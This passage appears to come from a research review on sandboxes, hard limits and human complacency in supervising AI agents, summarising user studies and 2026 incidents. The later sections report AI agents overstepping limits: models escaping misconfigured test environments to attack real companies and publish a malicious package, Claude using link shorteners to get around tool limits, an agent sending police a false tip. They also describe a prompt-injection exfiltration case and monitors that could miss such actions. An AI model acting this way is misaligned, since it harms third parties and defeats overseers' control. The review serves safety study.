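Developers may become less careful too, not only users. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that automatic rollback could make the developers who design agents less careful. Rollback undoes the steps an agent has already taken when a later one fails, for example by releasing money it has reserved. Each step comes with its own remedy, an approach database engineers have used for decades.

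Designers have to decide how strong the evidence of what a user wants must be before an agent acts without asking. Too many questions annoy customers, so if mistakes can easily be rolled back, designers may let the agent act on weaker evidence and clean up afterwards. This is another case of moral hazard, because the designers get a smoother product while other people bear some of the failures.

Suppose each question an agent asks costs its designer 10 cents in lost business. Without rollback, a mistake costs the designer 2 dollars in refunds and support, so the designer saves money if the agent asks whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If rollback reduces the designer's cost to 20 cents, that threshold rises to 50%. But suppose each mistake still costs the user a dollar in time and fees. When the chance of a mistake is 40%, acting without asking costs the designer 8 cents on average,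 which is less than the 10 cents for asking. It also costs the user 40 cents on average, so the total is 48 cents.

Some losses can't be rolled back. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a rental apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to provide. A security monitor outside the model correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. The hard limit protects the user's data but doesn't cover the lost deposit. A person might have negotiated with the agency or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

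Bhatia and Neuman still want agents to have rollback. They propose that each rollback should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused the failure, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This would help only if designers lost something, such as customers or permissions, when their agents scored poorly. They present the moral hazard as a hypothesis and note that nobody has measured it in working systems. Competition could also limit the hazard, since customers may leave a product that keeps making mistakes, even if it corrects them.

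### What applies to a hard limit

In the flight simulator, the participants were the only backup for malfunctions that the software missed. A hard limit doesn't need a backup for the harms it covers. For example, the operating system blocks an agent from writing outside the project folder whether or not the developer is watching. As long as the limit works, complacency can lead only to harms that the limit doesn't cover.

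Agents also differ from older automation in ways that could make complacency less severe. A driver has seconds to notice stopped traffic, but a developer can find a bug the next morning, provided the code hasn't reached customers. Coding agents also make many visible mistakes. The developers whom Baumann and colleagues studied objected to the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, so they were paying attention to it. But they may have been focusing on the quality of the code, and someone who corrects bad code all day can still approve a rare dangerous command without noticing.

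Risk compensation also takes a different form with agents. A driver responds to added safety by driving faster, whereas an agent's user can respond by checking less, handing over riskier work or giving the agent access to more accounts. A hard limit prevents some of this. With a 100-dollar cap, a user can't let the agent make larger purchases without raising the cap, but can let it make more purchases if the cap applies only to each order.

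Whether a limit reduces harm overall therefore depends on how much it covers and how much less carefully people check the rest. Suppose a user catches a share *d*₀ of an agent's dangerous actions without a limit and only *d*₁ with one, and the limit blocks a share *k* of those actions. If all the actions are equally harmful and the user is equally good at catching each kind, the limit reduces harm when

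*k* > (*d*₀ − *d*₁)/(1 − *d*₁).

If a hard limit makes a very careful user go from catching 90% of dangerous actions to catching 50%, it has to remove more than 80% of the danger to make that user safer. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. If a sandbox caused the same decline, it would only have to remove about 13% of the danger to make people safer. Complacency does the least harm among people who already caught little, which seems to describe many users of coding agents.

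If the user with the 5% detection rate also gives the agent twice as much work of the same kind, total harm rises unless the limit covers at least about 56% of the danger. The user may find the extra work worth some extra harm, but that harm can fall on customers or strangers who gain nothing from the work.

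## How people watch an AI agent that has visible safeguards

Research on cockpits and cars suggests that people may check a system less when it has a visible safeguard. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have examined how people supervise AI agents, but none compared supervision with and without a sandbox. They tested rules, warnings, automated checks and review screens, most of which are soft constraints or aids to supervision. These experiments can still show how people behave when they know they aren't the only protection against mistakes.

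### Rules that participants wrote themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study by Ting Yan, analysed data from 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a scripted day of emails, an airport trip and evening planning. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages.

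Participants in one group allowed or refused each action themselves. In another group, a model had already allowed eight required actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all the overreach. The remaining 35 participants began by setting rules to allow, require approval for, or forbid each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

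| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in every group, so the better-protected groups weren't simply refusing everything. Participants who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds writing them and answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action, but this difference could be due to chance.

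Ting Yan assigned the first 94 participants at random but later added people only to the rules group. Of those 94, only 16 wrote rules. Their rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of every action and 19 points less than automated review. This comparison is cleaner than one that includes the people added later, but with so few people the 25-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

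A "never" rule worked as a hard constraint in the simulation and stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions it covered. But participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for every category, so they had no hard limits. The experiment therefore shows more about how people supervise an agent than about how they behave under hard limits.

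A real product would also need a way to sort the agent's tools into categories. Ting Yan built a sorter based on a language model. In a separate test, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, so even a "never" rule would be a soft constraint if it relied on such a sorter.

### Why people approved more under their own rules

Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that their own rules sent back to them, or 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Ting Yan doesn't treat this gap as a causal estimate, because the two groups faced different decisions. Everyone in the comparison group saw all seven overreaching actions, but participants with rules saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Those most opposed to the agent reading their messages had probably chosen "never", so their refusals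 are missing from the 66.8% figure.

The missing refusals can't explain the whole gap. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total, and their rules settled 46 of these without a prompt. If they had refused all 46, they would still have approved 54% of the total. A different mix of actions can't explain the gap either, since the rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. The gap in blocked overreach was also at least as large without the people added later, who might have been more permissive.

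Badly chosen rules are another possible explanation, but they can explain only why protection didn't improve, not why it got worse. None of the required actions involved private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any required action. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable for people who didn't know what the agent would attempt, but only gave them the ordinary approval prompt. If they had answered the prompts as the comparison group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

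Complacency could explain why it got worse. People who have just written rules may feel that they have already made the important decisions. They may also take each prompt as a sign that the agent is behaving properly, because it is asking as instructed. If the rules had reassured participants, one might expect those with rules to feel more in control than the others. They did not reliably feel this way, but feelings of control were high in every group, which left little room for a difference. Approval fatigue is a less likely explanation, since participants with rules answered far fewer prompts than the comparison group.

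The results are therefore consistent with complacency but don't prove it. Approving overreach wasn't always careless. Even in the comparison group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Nobody had real money or messages at risk, and people may be stricter when they do.

### Warnings about a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings against a more serious danger. They built HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and recruited 303 people, most of whom used AI frequently. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The agent seemed to do its job but served the attacker, for example by ranking candidates unfairly or leaking personal information.

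Li and colleagues showed some participants a single notice at the start, others a reminder beside every answer, and others an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. When asked afterwards, 8.6% of people who saw the notice said they had noticed something unusual, compared with 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Fewer people could say what was wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert).

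The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. In a web search task, 50% of people given the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those given the notice. When the task was choosing transport for a trip, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. An interruption is less useful if the person then has to compare prices and timetables to find the problem.

The paper gives its group sizes as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set of sizes, the difference between the notice and the alert is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the reminder and the alert could be. Everyone received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the notice was better than no warning. Only 24% of the people who received the notice said they had seen it.

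Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but they were no better at noticing problems than the rest. This is another reason to distrust surveys of how closely people supervise agents. Technical specialists noticed slightly fewer problems than other participants.

Many people who missed the problem trusted the agent more afterwards, and Li and colleagues found larger increases with the reminder and the alert than with the notice. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Trust would probably have risen somewhat even without a warning, because these people had just watched the agent apparently do three jobs well. The stronger warnings also led more of the suspicious people to notice a problem, so those who still missed it may have been more trusting to begin with.

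Ratings of how pleasant the platform was to use suggest that this sorting isn't the whole explanation. Among people who missed the problem, the average rating was 4.59 with the alert and 4.12 with the notice. Including people who spotted the problem, the averages are still about 4.4 and 4.1. But finding a platform pleasant isn't the same as trusting it, so this is only indirect evidence that the alert reassured people.

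None of these warnings is a hard constraint, because the agent could do the same things with or without them. Even the alert let people continue once they had acknowledged it, so it protected only those who understood the problem and acted. By contrast, an agent without permission to send email can't leak anything that way, however much its user trusts it. HAT-Lab therefore can't show how well hard limits protect people.

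It does suggest that people judge an agent partly by the safeguards around it. If an alert can increase trust in a compromised agent, seeing a sandbox might too. A manager might then be less likely to question an agent's unfair ranking of job candidates, even though a sandbox doesn't prevent unfair rankings.

### Hidden and visible warnings

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden warnings with visible ones. For two weeks, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude ran a browser extension in which a second model checked each reply for problems such as invented facts or flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded its findings without showing them to users. In the second, it displayed them. It flagged about 43% of replies in the first week and 44% in the second.

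Nearly all participants said that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but they did not clearly become more careful, as the designers hoped, or less careful, as research on complacency might predict. The extension also put a "No issues detected" label under more than half of the replies in the second week, and reassurance from those labels could have cancelled out the caution that the warnings produced.

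The study had no control group whose warnings stayed hidden for both weeks, so other changes between the weeks could have masked an effect. It also involved chatbots, which mostly give answers, while an agent can delete a file before its user has read anything. The warnings were often debatable. When Elangovan and colleagues tested the checking model on 100 conversations, it agreed with them 75% of the time on whether there was a problem.

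### Showing the user's restriction beside the request

Reminding people of a limit may also make them more careful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the person remembers the restriction and knows how the agent made the file.

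Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 such requests each, half of which broke the user's restriction. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate was 43.3% when the screen also gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's restriction and a log of the agent's earlier actions. It fell to 24.2% when the screen also briefly stated the combined effect of those actions. Approval of legitimate requests fell much less, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

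The extra care took time. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest screen and 16 seconds with the simplest. Only 20 people used each screen, so the final improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. The restriction and the log appeared together, so either could have caused the earlier improvement.

Participants who wrote their own rules in Ting Yan's experiment became more permissive, whereas these volunteers became stricter. One difference is that the volunteers saw the restriction next to the request it applied to, while Ting Yan's participants wrote their rules once and then saw the same description of each action as everyone else. Perhaps people relax when a limit is in the background but check more carefully when they can judge a request against it. Researchers could test this by displaying participants' own rules in each approval prompt. Users might welcome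 that, since 15 of the 20 students studied by Pochampally and colleagues wanted better previews before the agent acted.

Hossain and colleagues also used the software behind their screen to block actions instead of explaining them. This cut one agent's rate of forbidden effects from 43.3% to 5%. The test used different cases from the experiment with volunteers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that blocking can prevent more harm than even a good explanation.

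More information doesn't always improve supervision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new review screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with the existing screen, people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is worrying because a review screen should help people doubt the agent when they have reason to.

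Supervising an agent can also make people more cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read a whole page. But they focused on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page.

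### Checks that cover only part of the work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of harm that safeguards don't cover. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, automated checks exposed an error in another two, and the checks missed an error in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

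Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This looks like overtrust in the checks, although participants still did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, such as running the code or questioning the agent.

Much of this effort couldn't have revealed the error. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example that already worked. In 35 they produced evidence of the error, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. Skill seemed to matter too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Complacency therefore explains at most some of the failures, since people who take a safeguard's limits seriously may still not know where to look.

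A failed check seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a sandbox that rarely blocks anything would give its user few reminders that the agent makes mistakes.

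Every task included the automated checks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have examined the code more carefully without them. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants the same faulty code with no checks.

### Delegation and checking in the same people

None of these experiments measured whether the same people both delegate more and check less because of a hard limit. In most of them, the researchers chose the tasks, so participants could check more or less carefully but couldn't hand over additional work. *Options, Not Clicks* did measure delegation, by counting how often people granted standing permissions, but it didn't measure how carefully they checked what the agent then did.

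The closest evidence comes from three practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues. They paid less attention to requests inside a sandbox and gave the agent more autonomy there, but still required approval for actions outside it. The survey of 203 developers also measured attention and autonomy in the same people, but did not link either to safeguards.

If a visible limit leads some people to delegate more and some to check less, more harm gets through when they are the same people. Suppose each user delegates ten dangerous actions that the limit wouldn't cover and catches half of them, so five cause harm. Once the limit is in place, half the users delegate twice as many and half catch only a quarter. The average rises to 8.75 harmful actions per user if these are different users, and to 10 if they are the same. Separate studies of delegation and checking would produce the same averages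 in either case.

Researchers could adapt Ting Yan's simulated day to measure both. Participants would choose how many errands to give the agent, and the researchers would set a fixed spending cap for a random half of the participants.

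## What limits leave uncovered and how to keep trust in line with it

A user who relies on a hard limit still has to watch for the harms it doesn't cover, which is difficult without knowing what they are. The agent may damage things inside the area where it is supposed to work, misuse a channel that the limit leaves open, or do its task badly. The limit may not apply to some parts of the product. Someone may also have configured the limit wrongly, so that it fails to stop harms it was designed to cover. The user is then just as exposed, and may not find out until after the harm is done.

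### Where harm gets past a working limit

A sandbox can't protect the files that an agent has to change. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had changed other projects in its workspace. Limiting the agent to a narrower folder could have protected those projects, but not the one it was working on.

Limits also have to leave some channels open. Claude Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent send other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. As Anthropic put it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company now restricts this traffic to the user's own session, and warns that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions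 in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes another open channel, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands. It doesn't cover the agent's file-editing tools, its connections to other software, or any scripts the developer has set to run automatically. Anthropic therefore warns that the sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work, which calls for a container or another boundary around the whole program. The developer in the opening case, who went to lunch once the sandbox was on, may have expected more protection than it gave.

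A limit can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a hostile project run its own code before Claude Code asked the developer whether to trust the project.

An agent can do harm without crossing any boundary. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the agent sent the police a false tip in which it claimed to recall seeing someone in the area. Its instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions. Anthropic admitted that they "did not rule out form submissions", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police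 system flagged the tip as spam. A hard limit could have blocked all form submissions, but it would also have blocked many ordinary things people do on websites.

### A test of consumer assistants

Personal assistants can contact the wrong people too. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested whether guardrails, checks that run before an assistant acts, prevent actions the user never agreed to. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, the assistant they tested. They built a simulated world where businesses and people had their own inboxes, websites and phone lines, and a simulated user answered the assistant's questions.

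Each of 60 tasks contained a trap. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they hadn't approved, and the assistant was supposed to ask before sending it. In matched cases the user wanted the message sent, so an assistant couldn't do well by refusing everything. Every task ran three times on Fo, on Fo without its guardrails, on three models with a one-sentence instruction, and on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which had fewer tools.

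| | Trap runs without a violation | Matched cases in which the assistant rightly went ahead | User's replies per trap run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with a basic instruction | 59–75% | 94–95% | 0.23–0.50 |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Fo | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |

Olieslagers and colleagues call the first of these figures the trust rate, although it measures the assistant's conduct, not anyone's trust in it. The guardrails halved the number of runs with a violation, from 20 of 173 to 10 of 172, and the user had to answer only slightly more questions. They helped most with private details, where the share of runs without a violation rose from 79% to 91%.

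The guardrails did not improve the assistant's judgement. With or without them, it decided to send much the same unrequested emails, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. The guardrail held each email while the assistant asked the user, who could refuse to send it. Where no guardrail applied, Fo, the version with guardrails, made commitments on the user's behalf as readily as the version without them, such as by accepting a meeting in an email thread the user had handed over.

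Someone whose assistant checks before it sends doubtful emails could easily conclude that it checks before making any commitment. That would be overtrust caused by what Lee and See call low functional specificity. The test can't show whether people make this mistake, because it used a simulated user that always had definite preferences. A real user might also approve a held email without reading it, so Fo could do worse in practice than in the test.

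Wajo designed both the assistant and the traps, which is another reason to treat the results with some caution. The privacy guardrail also removed too much. In most of the messages it changed, it deleted something the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates.

### Isolated environments with an open connection

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened because people trusted a boundary that didn't exist. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack, including through capture-the-flag exercises in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model runs without the safeguards that would block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the company wants to know what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this practice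 "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

The models had a lot of autonomy in these exercises. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden information, and the runs that went wrong each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, machines that were supposed to be sealed off could reach the internet, while Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. Neither company noticed until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three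 incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

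In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup and wrote that its models had arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with stronger hints that its targets were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Training had therefore reduced the problem, but isolation was still necessary. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

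Once Anthropic knew about the open connection, it gave its models less autonomy. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and it also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic resumed the evaluations after adding more layers, including a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. At the end of August, some training environments still needed review.

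In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, after a continuing review of transcripts found the false murder tip and other unintended actions on real websites. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic described these cases as much less severe than the earlier incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

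The UK AI Security Institute also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests after an incident in which it had deliberately given a model access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

These events support the institutional version of the claim. Anthropic let models without their usual safeguards work for many hours because it believed a boundary was in place, and it withdrew much of that freedom when it learned there was none. The boundary itself can't have increased the models' autonomy, because it was missing. For about six months, Anthropic was in the same position as the "belief only" group in the experiment on the behavioural version, granting as much autonomy as if a limit had been in force.

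Other motives probably played a part. Anthropic had removed the safeguards to measure what its models could do, and publicity may have contributed to the later restrictions. The tests resumed with more monitoring as well as better isolation, so Anthropic no longer treated a hard limit as sufficient.

### What reassurance can cost

Even a correctly configured limit can leave its user worse off. In the threshold example, the cap let the user save 20 dollars of supervision per task and accept an expected loss of 5 dollars. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a 10,000-dollar loss that the cap doesn't cover, perhaps because subtly wrong code reaches a customer. That risk adds 10 dollars to the expected loss and reduces the gain from 15 dollars to 5 dollars per task.

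The 0.1% chance depends on the user still glancing at the finished work and catching some mistakes. If the cap reassures the user so much that they stop checking, and the chance rises to 0.2%, the gain becomes a loss.

| Dollars per task | User still glances at the work | User has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision saved | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss under the cap | −5 | −5 |
| Expected uncovered loss | −10 | −20 |
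| Net result | 5 | −5 |

The user breaks even when the chance is 0.15%. A glance that cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth 10 dollars. If it takes 2 dollars' worth of time, the user should keep glancing and will gain 3 dollars a task.

The user is unlikely to learn this from experience. Over 200 tasks, someone who glances has an 82% chance of seeing no uncovered loss, compared with 67% for someone who doesn't, so most people in either group would conclude that their habits were fine.

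The 5-dollar loss assumes that supervision catches every problem. A user who supervises every task but catches only 5% of the problems, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, would spend 20 dollars on supervision and still lose almost 24 dollars on average to the problems they missed. The reassured user spends nothing on supervision and loses 25 dollars, which is about 19 dollars less in total.

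### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to state what a limit covers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code does this well by naming the tools its built-in sandbox leaves out. However, no one appears to have tested whether such statements change how people supervise an agent. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The drivers using cruise control and the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues knew what their safeguards left out but often failed to compensate for it. Neither study had a comparison group that knew less, so the information may still have helped somewhat.

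Where a statement appears could matter more than how clear it is. Hossain and colleagues had some success showing the user's restriction beside each request. A product could show coverage the same way, for example by displaying "the sandbox does not restrict this tool" when the agent is about to use a tool the sandbox doesn't cover. This also seems to be untested.

Designers can also make the remaining work easy to check, which is where HAT-Lab's alerts helped most. But the check has to be able to reveal the error, which rerunning an example that already works can't do. A faster check also isn't necessarily more accurate, as with the review screen that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. For a purchase, a useful check might be a single line with the total price, the seller and the refund terms.

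If an agent's changes wait for review before they take effect, the user can judge the finished work instead of each command. Anthropic advises developers to review writable folders after an unattended run. On Linux, they should also check anything the session created, because the standalone version of the sandbox decides which files to protect at launch and doesn't cover any that appear later. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they may pay more attention to larger pieces of work. No one has tested whether people with a sandbox review changes as carefully as people without one.

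Making actions reversible reduces the harm from whatever the user misses. If a backup cut the 10,000-dollar loss in the example to 2,000 dollars, even the user who had stopped glancing would gain 11 dollars a task. Reversal works for deleted files, but hardly at all for information that has left the user's control. The Python repository's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but 15 systems had already run it. Bhatia and Neuman worry that rollback makes designers careless. It might also make users careless, but neither possibility has been tested.

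Developers can keep prompts for actions that the limit doesn't cover. Fo's guardrails are the best example, since they stopped unrequested emails while adding about one question in every 20 trap runs. But they depended on a simulated user who gave the right answer, and the real people in Ting Yan's experiment often approved overreach when asked. Rare prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but researchers still need to test whether people read them more carefully once a sandbox has removed the routine ones.

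A limit helps only if it works, and only a test of the boundary can show whether it does. Anthropic now asks the partners who run its cyber evaluations to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The partners should also have the model look for a way out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another route. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that it has no access, which may be false.

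Some evidence suggests that such tests are needed. When Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. The company hasn't published how many faults the new checks catch, so their effectiveness is unproven.

Ordinary users can test a boundary too. A developer could ask the agent to create a harmless file outside the project folder, once with a shell command and once with its editing tool. With Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the results could differ. Anthropic also cautions that the standalone sandbox can start without errors even if it hasn't loaded the developer's settings. If the settings file is missing, the sandbox blocks network access and allows writing only to a few default locations. That is a safe way to fail, whereas the built-in sandbox by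 default runs commands without protection when it fails.

Monitoring can catch some of what a boundary test misses. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents the company disclosed in July. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5's actions because it would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to retrieve the agent's logs afterwards.
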